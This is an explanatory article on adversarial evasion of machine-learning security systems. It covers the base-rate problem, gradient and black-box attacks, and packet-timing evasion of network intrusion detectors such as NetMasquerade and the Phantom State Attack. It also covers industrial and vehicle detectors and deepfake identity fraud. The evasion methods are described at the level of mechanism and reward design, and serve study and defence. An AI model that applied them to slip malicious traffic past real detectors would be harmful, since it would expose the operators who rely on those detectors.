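# How AI-based security systems are fooled: evasion of intrusion detection, deepfake fraud and misclassified targets

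## What does it mean to fool an AI-based security system?

An AI-based security system uses a learned model to decide whether traffic, a file, a person or an object is a threat or is authorised. A learned model is a program that gets its internal settings from training on examples, whereas older security software applies rules written by hand. Some people have a reason to want wrong answers from these models, which companies run on their networks and email, banks use when a customer opens an account from a phone, and armed forces use to pick out objects in aerial pictures.

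The wrong answer an attacker wants depends on the system. An intrusion detection system watches a network or computer for signs of attack, and a malware detector checks files for malicious code. The attacker wants either one to classify something malicious as harmless. An identity check compares a face, voice or document with a record, and an attacker wants to be accepted as somebody else. Target and threat recognition looks for weapons, vehicles or people in camera images and other sensor data. An adversary may want it to miss a real tank or to report a plywood one as real.

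The word "fooled" loosely covers several kinds of failure. An attacker may cause a model to make an error, or the model may err without an attacker. In other cases, the model answers correctly or isn't involved, and the attacker deceives the person who has to act. These failures have different remedies, so it matters which one occurred.

### Scores, thresholds and rare threats

Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system raises an alert or accepts a match. A false negative is a threat that the system misses, and a false positive is a harmless case that it flags. Raising the threshold on an intrusion detector reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the operator who sets it is choosing a trade-off between the two.

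In an identity check the score measures resemblance, so the attacker wants to push it up instead of down. The missed threat is then an impostor whom the system accepts. (Biometrics engineers usually count from the other side and treat a wrongly accepted impostor as a false positive.)

A detector has to be more accurate than most people would guess, because the base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats, is low. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows (a flow is one exchange of data between two machines) and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious flows and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 99 true alerts. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless flows, which adds about 10,000 false alerts. An analyst who opens an alert at random therefore has roughly a 1% chance of finding an attack.

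Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper from 2000, made this argument about intrusion detectors in general. The quantity an operator cares about is the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. Write p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, and Bayes' rule gives

P(intrusion | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate f affects the share of alerts that are real much more than the detection rate does. In the example, perfect detection would add only one true alert. To make half of all alerts real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. This is why Axelsson called the false alarm rate the limiting factor.

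The example's false alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors raise false alarms on around 1% of harmless cases, with rare exceptions reaching 0.1%. At 1%, the same network would produce 100,000 false alerts.

People who build detectors have this problem even when they know the theory. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models that look for malicious commands by attackers who "live off the land", meaning they use programs already on the machine. When the developers checked for false positives to tune the models, they found far more than they expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They could have tuned the models further, at the risk of missing more attacks.

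A laboratory test can hide the problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of threats that the system catches), and warns that precision misleads when the test data contain too many threats. The detector above has a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half malicious, but 1% on the network.

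None of this requires an attacker who knows anything about the model, but it can help one who does, because an operator with 10,000 false alerts has a strong reason to raise the threshold.

### Evading a detector with three features

An evasion attack changes an input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong answer, without altering the model. The changed input is an adversarial example. A toy detector is enough to show how it works. Suppose that the detector reduces each flow to three numbers, or features, and computes

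s = 2a − b + 0.5c

with an alert whenever s is above 1. A malicious flow with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1 scores 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the alert goes off.

The attacker has to lower the score by 1. If every feature can move, the best plan is to lower a, raise b and lower c, all by the same amount δ. The score then falls by 2δ + δ + 0.5δ = 3.5δ. A change of 1/3.5, or about 0.286, in each feature brings the score exactly to the threshold, so any slightly larger change is enough. Of the eight ways to move the three features up or down by 0.29 each, only lowering a, raising b and lowering c prevents the alert.

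An attacker usually can't change every feature. If a measures something the attack needs, b can only rise and c can only fall, the score drops by only 1.5δ. The attacker must then change both b and c by more than 0.667, over twice as much as before. The attack still works, but the larger change may break something or attract attention.

If the operator, tired of false alarms, raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5, the original flow still triggers an alert, but an attacker who can change all three features now needs to change each by only 0.143. The base rate therefore makes evasion easier by pushing operators to raise the threshold.

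The features a, b and c belong to what researchers call feature space, the numbers that a model receives. Software computes those numbers from real packets, files or objects, which make up the problem space. An attacker who has found numbers that fool the model also needs a real object that produces them and still does harm. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik distinguished feature-space attacks, which assume arbitrary changes to the numbers, from realizable attacks, which modify the file itself and keep its malicious effect. The two can differ widely for network traffic, because packets have to obey protocols.

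For some file types it is narrow. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each feature counted how often a particular keyword occurred. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the researchers only let the counts increase, much like b in the toy detector. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%, the linear detector missed nearly all the malicious files after as few as 5 to 10 keywords were added.

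### Following the gradient

A linear detector has one fixed weight per feature, and an attacker can tell from the weights which way to change each feature. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so one fixed weight can't describe it. The local substitute is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each input number changes slightly from its current value. An attacker who can compute the gradient changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats.

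Biggio and colleagues limited the total change to the input and looked for the lowest score within that limit. They went beyond the threshold because an input that only just crosses it stops working as soon as the operator adjusts the threshold slightly.

The researchers' neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than their linear detector. This was because the score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards the features of known legitimate files, the attack made progress again. The networks had looked robust partly because the first attack was weak, and the same has happened many times since with defences tested only against known attacks.

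In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a label of their choice. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. A well-known image classifier labelled every altered picture in one set an ostrich.

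The experiments showed that fooling the networks took carefully chosen changes, not just any disturbance. In one small network that read handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every training image. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

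In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy detector, but with many more features. If a linear model has n features with weights of average size m, shifting each feature by ε in the direction that helps the attacker moves the score by ε × m × n. This total grows with n, so tiny shifts can add up to a large change when there are many features, such as the many thousands of pixel values in an image. With 1,000 features and weights of average size 1, a shift of 0.001 in each has the same effect as the shift of 0.286 in the three-feature example.

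They argued that neural networks, although they are not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work in one step. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. J measures the model's error, which training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows how that error would respond to a change in each input number. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each gradient value, and ε sets how far each input number moves. The attacker adds the result, η, to x. On the toy detector, the formula gives "a down, b up, c down", which is the best attack described earlier.

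The method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A security operator therefore cannot count on low confidence to reveal that a model has been fooled.

There are other explanations besides the linear account. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current reference on terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions the possibility that models rely on features that predict the label well but do not match human perception. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the attacker.

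The subject did not begin with neural networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) say many people wrongly believe it started in 2014. Researchers had shown a decade earlier that small changes to the wording of a message would get it past a linear spam filter. NIST traces related theory to 1988.

### What the attacker has to know

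Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know, and its terms are now the common ones. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has little or none and sees at most the model's outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for instance, know the features but not the trained weights. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box tests are meant to measure a system against the worst case. They also include adaptive attacks in this category, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat.

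Few intruders hold a copy of the detector they face. They have two ways round this.

One is to query the model. If it returns scores, an attacker can recover the gradient by experiment. For example, the toy detector gives the flow a score of 2.0. Raising a by 0.1 raises the score to 2.2, so the weight of a must be 2. Two more queries give the remaining weights. A neural network takes many more queries, because each estimate holds only near one point. If the model returns only a verdict, the attacker can still explore the boundary between "alert" and "no alert" by trial and error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this.

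A real target may not allow even a few hundred queries. Researchers mostly count queries to models that anyone can query and get an answer from. An intruder doesn't receive the intrusion detector's verdict and has to infer it. Wenke Lee, who moderated the panel at the National Academies workshop, described a crude way to do this, which is to send test packets and note which ones get through. Each failure may leave an alert in the defender's records.

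The other way is to train a substitute model on the same task, use its gradient to craft adversarial examples, and send those to the real target. This works when the examples transfer, meaning that inputs crafted against one model also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this, though the error rate on transferred examples ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs of digit classifiers they compared.

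Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer in an attack that needs only the target's labels. They submitted a small set of inputs to the target, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and used the substitute to choose the next inputs to submit. They aimed to copy the target's boundary between classes, so the substitute did not otherwise have to be especially accurate. A neural network hosted by the online service MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that those two attacks took 800 queries. The researchers had set up the target models through their own accounts, so the figures are for ordinary classifiers that nobody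 was defending.

Transfer seems to work because models that learn the same task end up with similar boundaries. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the targets. The PDF experiments also support this explanation. With a surrogate trained on only 100 files, Biggio and colleagues evaded the detectors almost as often as with full knowledge. They assumed, however, that the attacker knew the features and the type of model, and could get the target's labels for those files.

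Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might hope, though the attacker still has to guess which features it uses and can't be sure that an example built against another model will work on the one occasion that counts. Researchers still disagree about how much knowledge to grant an attacker in a test. *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021), the report of a German-American research workshop, lists the lack of agreement on realistic threat models among the most controversial questions in the field.

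### Failures that are not evasion

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Several other failures look the same from outside because a threat gets through, but better adversarial robustness would do little or nothing to prevent them.

In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training. In an example Lee gave from his own research, his team sent fake network flows alongside a real attack. Training on the mixture produced a faulty model for detecting worms (malware that spreads by itself). A poisoning attacker needs some influence over what the model learns from, whereas an evader attacks the finished model without changing it.

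AI systems can make errors without an adversary. McDaniel and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system fails in unusual weather it has not encountered before. Tekeste and colleagues leave such shifts in the data outside their definition of robustness, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude plain inaccuracy. The distinction between natural error and deliberate evasion is clear in principle but can be hard to draw in an investigation. If a system misses a vehicle under a wet tarpaulin, for example, the cause may be an accident or deliberate camouflage.

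Credential theft is a different kind of attack. When an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the login system works as designed by accepting it. A detector that watches for odd behaviour may later miss the intruder, which is a false negative, but the intruder has not crafted an input against the model. The NIST report leaves conventional cyberattacks like this to older classifications.

Language models have made another attack possible, called prompt injection. An attacker places text in data, such as a file, and a language model that reads the data treats the text as an instruction. This resembles evasion because the attacker changes the input and not the model. However, it has little to do with thresholds or small numerical changes, and NIST classifies it separately.

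The terms cause the most confusion with deepfakes. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that imitates a real person or invents one. It can defeat an identity check without being an adversarial example. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues describe a well-known attack in which researchers printed a pair of eyeglass frames that led face recognition systems to miss the wearer or take him for someone else. The model makes a mistake that a human would not, since a person looking at the wearer sees the same man in odd glasses.

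A good deepfake of a bank customer looks like the customer to a human as well. When the face-matching model gives it a high score, the model has measured the resemblance correctly. The error lies in the step from "this looks like her" to "she is here". Liveness detection, a check that a biometric sample comes from a live person who is present, exists to support that step. An attacker can go at it with a presentation attack, which shows a fake such as a mask or a screen to a genuine camera or microphone, or with an injection attack, which feeds fake media into the data stream in place of the device's output. (Injection in this sense has nothing to do with prompt injection.)

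NIST uses a broader definition of evasion that includes masks and deepfakes. Its main real-world example is the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. That figure includes both successful and failed attempts, and it doesn't separate deepfakes from masks or pictures of other people. Under the narrower definition, most of these attempts were imitations. Researchers were already studying imitations before the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Tekeste and colleagues mention early experiments in which fake fingerprints fooled fingerprint readers.

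A deepfake can also be an adversarial example. A forger might add a calculated disturbance to a fake video so that a model trained to spot synthetic video rates it as probably real. Other deepfakes are aimed at people, with no model involved, as when a clerk takes a video call from someone with the finance director's face and voice.

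## How can malicious traffic pass an AI-based intrusion detector?

Many AI-based intrusion detectors classify traffic by the size and number of packets and the time between them, not by the packets' contents, which are often encrypted. The sender controls some of these features, so an attacker can try to change them and still carry out the attack.

### From packet to alert

Some network detectors group packets by flow. Others also divide each flow into fixed-length time windows and treat the packets in each window as a group. Software then computes features for each group. A simple detector might use five: the number of packets, the total bytes, the time the packets span, and the mean and standard deviation of the time between packets. CICFlowMeter, a widely used tool, computes more than 80. The model turns the features into a score, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert. A detector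 in the traffic's path may also drop the packets.

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless traffic. Others learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Kitsune, which researchers often use as a test target, works the second way. It trains autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, on harmless traffic. They rebuild unfamiliar traffic badly, so Kitsune uses the size of the error to score how abnormal the traffic is.

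An attacker has the most influence at the start of this pipeline. They can choose when to send each packet and can add packets just to change the statistics. But the victim's machine determines the replies, and the network adds delays. An outside attacker normally can't change the model, the threshold or the software that computes the features.

The victim's replies can help reveal an attack. In CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of recorded traffic, each of seven features can separate attacks from harmless flows with more than 97% accuracy by itself. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, removed these features as likely shortcuts. Four of the seven describe only packets travelling back from the victim, which an attacker can change only indirectly, by sending something that makes the victim answer differently.

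A sender can tell when a detector drops packets as malicious, because no reply arrives, but not when the detector only raises an alert.

### Numbers that no packets can produce

A flow of 10 packets totalling 5,000 bytes over 9 seconds has a mean packet size of 500 bytes and a mean gap of one second. An attacker who alters only these statistics, rather than the packets themselves, might find that the detector raises no alert if the mean size falls to 400 bytes and everything else stays the same. No such flow can exist, because 10 packets with a mean size of 400 bytes total 4,000 bytes, not 5,000.

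A real attacker could lower the mean packet size to about 386 bytes by adding four packets of 100 bytes each. But the added packets also change three other features. They raise the packet count to 14 and the total size to 5,400 bytes, and they shorten the mean gap between packets to 0.69 seconds.

Experiments that alter features directly often produce values that no real traffic could have. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) checked whether altered features still obeyed the basic arithmetic that links packet counts, durations and the gaps between packets. When attacks changed features without regard to packets, roughly 44% to 67% of the results violated that arithmetic.

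Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned this difficulty into a general theory. A real attack has to satisfy four kinds of constraint, which look like this for network traffic:

- Available transformations. The attacker can delay a packet or add one, but can't take back a packet that has arrived or rewrite the victim's reply.
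- Preserved semantics. The traffic must still do its job. A flood that slows to a trickle may pass the detector, but it no longer floods anything.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The change must survive whatever happens before the model runs. If a firewall discards odd packets first, packets added to shift the statistics may never be counted.
- Plausibility. The result shouldn't look strange to an analyst or to a simple check.

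Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted changes side-effect features. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker would like to make, the real object ends up at

x + δ + η

where η collects everything that moved because the object had to obey the constraints. In the example, δ is the drop in mean packet size, and η includes the four extra packets and the shorter gaps.

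Changing one feature of the traffic can also change others, and these side effects can force the attacker to make a larger change or cause the attack to fail. The toy detector from the previous section computed s = 2a − b + 0.5c, gave a malicious flow a score of 2 and had a threshold of 1. If the attacker can raise b alone, an increase of just over 1 is enough to bring the score below the threshold. If each unit of b also adds half a unit of c, it lowers the score by only 0.75, and the attacker needs to add more than 1.33 units of b. If each unit of b adds two units of c, raising b doesn't change the score.

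Success rates from experiments on features therefore tend to be too high. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the need to turn altered features back into packets prevents the direct use of gradient-based attacks in most cases, although researchers still dispute how practical evasion is. It also points out that researchers who did alter packets had not tested whether the altered traffic still did harm.

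### Imitating ordinary traffic

An attacker can avoid this problem by changing the packets directly, which changes the features computed from them. Attackers were altering packets long before detectors used learned models. In 2001, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich described how an attacker could evade a network intrusion detector by exploiting packets that the detector and the receiving computer would interpret differently. Mimicry attacks, which make malicious traffic resemble harmless traffic, came later.

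TANTRA, a 2022 attack by Sharon and colleagues, evades machine-learning detectors by mimicking the timing of normal traffic. It learns the delays between packets in a network's normal traffic and re-times the malicious packets to match. According to Ennaji and colleagues, it evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average across eight attacks. It didn't need to query a detector, but it needed a recording of normal traffic from the target network. Another method, by Han and colleagues in 2021, required knowledge of how the detector computed its features.

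Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present NetMasquerade in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. The system needs feedback from the detector but no knowledge of its model, features or training data. The researchers assume a detector that sits in the path of the traffic, ignores the contents of packets, and drops or slows whatever it classifies as malicious. The attacker can then send harmless test traffic with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack and see whether anything comes back. The attack is called "hard-label" because the attacker gets only the detector's verdict, without a score.

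The first of NetMasquerade's two parts is Traffic-BERT, a model of ordinary traffic based on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Traffic-BERT treats a flow as a sentence, with packet sizes and the delays between packets as its words. The researchers trained it on more than a million flows from a public archive of internet backbone traffic. It can fill a gap in a flow with a value that would be normal at that point.

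The second part selects where to make the gaps using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. At each step it can re-time one packet or insert one meaningless packet, so a flow of n packets offers 2n + 1 possible actions. Traffic-BERT fills in the new delay or the new packet's size, and the program sends the result and checks whether it gets through. The original packets keep their contents and sizes.

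The reward for a step has three terms:

r = r_E + β·r_D + γ·r_M

r_E is the increase in the share of the flow's packets that get past the detector. r_D is −1 for every step, which favours attacks that need few changes. r_M keeps the attack effective. For a flood, it depends on the sending rate. For an attack whose harm lies in the contents of the packets, it can be zero, since the contents stay the same. The weights β and γ set how much r_D and r_M count. Once trained, the program can estimate when a flow is ready without feedback.

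The researchers tested NetMasquerade on six detectors and 12 kinds of attack, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and encrypted attacks on websites. These combinations make up 72 of the 80 scenarios they report, and the other eight seem to be tests on eight datasets against a hardened defence. No flow needed more than 10 modification steps. The success rate is the share of malicious flows that the detector missed.

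| Detector | How it decides | NetMasquerade | Random changes to timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Groups flows by repeating patterns in their packets | 98.8% | 10.9% |
| FlowLens | Many decision trees vote (a random forest) | 97.2% | 18.0% |
| NetBeacon | Decision trees, in a design for network switches | 98.1% | 19.4% |
| Recurrent network | Neural network reads sizes and delays in order | 97.8% | 12.6% |
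| CICFlowMeter with a neural network | Neural network reads over 80 flow statistics | 96.3% | 22.2% |
| Kitsune | Autoencoders trained on normal traffic | 91.8% | 11.7% |

Liu and colleagues report an overall rate of "over 96.65%", the average of these six rates. The lowest rate for a single combination was 74.75%, for encrypted spam against the neural network with CICFlowMeter. Spam was generally difficult to get past the detectors, and four of the six kept its success rate below 85%.

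As in image recognition, the same number of random changes mostly failed. Both parts of NetMasquerade contributed to the difference, though the position of a change seems to matter even more than its content. Success against two detectors fell by 56% on average when the researchers kept Traffic-BERT but picked the positions at random, and by 37.4% when they kept the learned positions but filled them with random values.

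The flooding attacks also stayed effective by the researchers' measure. They compared the distribution of bandwidth before and after the changes using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and got 0.009 and 0.013 for two kinds of flood. They argue that the other attacks remain just as harmful because their contents didn't change. That is plausible, but they replayed recorded traffic and didn't attack working machines.

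The attack needed relatively few probes to get this feedback. Against NetBeacon, it reached 70.4% of its final success rate after 500 probes and 88.9% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that common products wouldn't flag this volume as a scan. But every blocked probe is still a detection, and an analyst who investigates it may find the attacker before the real attack begins. If the operator only logs alerts and lets traffic through, the attack gets no feedback to train on.

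There are other reasons to expect evasion to succeed less often outside the laboratory. The detectors were copies that the researchers trained themselves, mostly on equal numbers of malicious and harmless flows, and nobody was adjusting them during the attack. Some also performed poorly before anyone tried to evade them. Kitsune's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.66 on one of the web attacks. On the other hand, the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on validation data (examples set aside for tuning). An operator who gets too many false alarms might set them higher, which would help the attacker.

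The hardened defence was BARS, which is "certifiably robust", meaning it mathematically guarantees that changes to the features below a certain size can't alter the verdict. Liu and colleagues added it to Whisper and to the recurrent network, but NetMasquerade still had a high success rate on all eight datasets. On some of them, the attack succeeded more often than it did without BARS, probably because the random noise that BARS adds makes the model less accurate.

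The guarantee still held, but it covers only small changes in feature space, and a small change to traffic can be a large change there. In the example above, four extra packets raised the packet count by 40%. A guarantee that holds for changes of up to, say, 5% would not cover that.

### Moving packets across a window boundary

In the Phantom State Attack, which Ennaji and colleagues introduced in 2026, the attacker changes only the timing of their own packets. The attack targets the step in the pipeline that divides time into windows. It uses no feedback or queries, no copy of the detector and no model of normal traffic.

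Suppose a detector uses 10-second windows, and five attack packets arrive at 9.2, 9.5, 9.8, 10.1 and 10.4 seconds. Three fall into one window and two into the next. If the attacker delays the first three by less than a second each, all five land in the later window. The packets and their order are unchanged, but the detector now computes features for one group of five instead of two smaller groups. The name "phantom state" refers to the resulting picture of the network, which doesn't match what happened.

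To avoid attracting attention, the attack limits how far it moves a packet. The limit for a flow f is

β_f = min(σ_f, Δ_max)

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the gaps between the flow's own packets and Δ_max is an overall cap. If a packet is further than this from the nearest window boundary, it stays where it is. A flow that sends packets as regularly as a metronome has a σ_f near zero, so the attack hardly touches it.

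The researchers tested this attack on two industrial network traffic datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, against three types of model: a random forest, a simple neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With the cap at its maximum of one second, the attack's results ranged from total failure to near-complete success. The percentages are the shares of previously detected malicious windows that the model missed after the attack.

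| Dataset | Traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT | Ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT | Backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT | Denial of service | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ToN-IoT | Scanning | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT | Password attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT | Distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT | Interception | 0% | 0% | 0% |
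| DataSense | Distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense | Denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense | Brute force | 29% | 65% | 27% |
| DataSense | Reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense | Interception | 25% | 53% | 26% |
| DataSense | Malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense | Web attacks | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Evasion succeeds most often for denial-of-service traffic in one dataset and almost never in the other, but the label covers two different kinds of attack. In DataSense, these attacks tie up a server by holding many connections open with a slow trickle of packets. A window may then contain only a few packets, so moving them changes its features a great deal. Packets also crossed window boundaries in the traffic where evasion failed, but the features did not change enough to alter the detector's verdict.

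The high success rates on DataSense probably overstate how often the attack evades detection. If the attack moves every packet out of a window, that window produces no record, and Ennaji and colleagues count this as a success. Those packets then fall in a neighbouring window, where the detector may still flag them. The researchers acknowledge that emptied windows account for part of the success on slow traffic, but their table doesn't show how much, because it gives only one rate for each type. Overall accuracy on DataSense denial of service stayed above 91% under attack, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that misses nearly all malicious traffic.

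Some of the other numbers are also uncertain. The interception results are based on about 16 usable flows. The neural network's accuracy on ransomware fell to 49.3% at the largest cap, but it was already only 76.6% at the smallest. The study excluded two other types of traffic because too few of their flows had the three packets the attack requires.

A defender can also look for the timing shifts. The researchers ran four checks for irregular timing on the backdoor traffic. With the smallest shifts, 83.6% of the altered traffic passed all four. With the largest, which the table above reports, only 34.0% did. The attacker therefore has to choose between changing the verdict and staying unnoticed. Checks that compared a flow with its own usual variation were almost useless, as expected, since the attack is designed to stay within that variation. A check for drifting clocks did much better.

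For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues ran an attack that queries the model and changes features directly. It succeeded far more often on backdoor traffic, but needed 29,120 queries. Other traffic types took between 10 and 328,870. NetMasquerade, which also gets feedback but works on packets, succeeded with flood traffic more than 80% of the time against every detector, while the Phantom State Attack hardly affected the ToN-IoT floods. The datasets and detectors differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but feedback appears to help an attacker a lot.

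### Does the type of model matter?

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) examined which type of model is hardest to fool. They trained three models on 1.2 million flows from a network of connected devices, then altered the flows' features using the fast gradient sign method and a stronger version that takes many small steps.

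Raj and colleagues compared three models. On unaltered traffic, the random forest was the most accurate, at 99.98%. But a single-step attack that changed each feature by at most 0.01 standard deviations cut its accuracy to 26.8%. Under the same attack, an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, kept 85.0%, and the model they call a convolutional network kept 95.5%. The strongest attack reduced all three to between 28% and 30%. Raj and colleagues attribute the random forest's weakness to its decision trees, which compare features with fixed values, so a tiny change can send a flow down a different branch. They recommend convolutional networks for real deployments.

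The evidence does not fully support that recommendation. The "convolutional" network has only fully connected layers. The attacks changed features, not packets. The features also included each flow's identifier and timestamp, which could also explain the collapse in accuracy. Researchers recording such data usually run each attack at a set time, so a forest can score almost perfectly by learning when each attack ran. A slight shift in the timestamp would then be enough to make it misclassify the flow. The accuracy after the attack is also suspicious, because harmless flows made up 26.9% of the test data and a model that labelled everything harmless would get the same result.

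Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared 15 models on a different dataset. She used eight methods to craft adversarial examples against one neural network, then tested them on all the models. The random forest again did badly, with its recall falling from 97% to 65% on a test set that mixed altered and unaltered attacks. LightGBM held up best, with its recall falling only from 98% to 87%. It also consists of decision trees with fixed cut-off values, so those values can't fully explain the random forest's poor result.

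The order changes again in the experiments that altered packets. The Phantom State Attack usually did more damage to the neural network than to the two tree-based models. NetMasquerade beat the random forest in FlowLens about as often as it beat the neural networks. Kitsune's autoencoders resisted NetMasquerade somewhat better than the rest, but TANTRA had already evaded the same type of model almost every time. Across the experiments, high accuracy on ordinary test data was a poor guide to how a detector would do against an attacker.

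Newer types of model can add a point of attack. Tabular foundation models read a set of labelled example flows each time they classify a new one, so they don't need separate training for each network. With 10 doctored examples among 2,000, Nassiri and colleagues got 96% of malicious flows carrying a chosen marker past one such model and 99.7% past another. This is closer to poisoning than to evasion, since the attacker needs access to the examples. Ordinary evasion also worked on these models, though the researchers say they altered features without checking whether real traffic could produce them.

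### Factories and vehicles

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, and their detectors often monitor readings from that equipment as well as the network. Attackers therefore face a constraint that they don't face on office networks, because the readings have to be physically consistent with each other. If a pump is filling a tank, the water level should rise. An attacker who fakes one reading and leaves the others alone may create a contradiction that the detector is designed to detect.

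The number of readings an attacker must control depends on the method. Ennaji and colleagues describe two studies from 2020. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old, normal readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the features. Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on a water-treatment system by altering fewer than 3 of 12 sensors on average, but their attacker seems to have had access to the model's gradients.

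*FEVA-ICS* (2026) is a benchmark that tests industrial detectors without such access. It compares the two approaches from the previous section, transfer from a substitute model and direct queries. For the queries, the researchers designed an attack called CorrShift, which keeps the altered values physically plausible and consistent over time. CorrShift consistently worked more often and more widely than the transferred examples. An operator who tests only with general-purpose methods from image recognition will therefore probably overrate the detector.

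Researchers have tested few of these attacks on working equipment. *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* notes that they generally add the evasion to existing recordings. In a recording, the plant can't respond to what the attacker does.

Cars are a harder target in some respects, because the meaning of the messages on their internal network is often a trade secret and forged messages have to fit into live traffic at the right moment. But the network, called the CAN bus, has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker who controls one of the car's electronic units can send messages that appear to come from another. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked several detectors that check the contents of these messages. With full knowledge of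 the detector, they reduced its performance by up to 60%. The reduction was up to 39% when they had only the training data, and up to 43% when they knew neither the detector nor its training data and used a substitute model trained on separate data.

Those are the best cases for the attacker. When Longari and colleagues worked without full knowledge, some of their changes made the malicious messages easier to detect than the originals.

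## Do real attackers evade deployed detectors this way?

Most of the evasion described so far took place in laboratories, where the researchers knew the detector, saw its verdicts or both. In the March 2026 draft of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University argue that attackers on real networks rarely have those advantages.

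### The sceptical case

Most published attacks change the features directly, which an outsider can't do. An attacker who can only send packets also needs to know which features the detector computes from the packets and how it rescales those features. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that many attacks described as black-box assume this knowledge. An attacker could guess that the detector uses the features in popular public datasets, but the operator may have chosen others, perhaps because senders have little influence over them.

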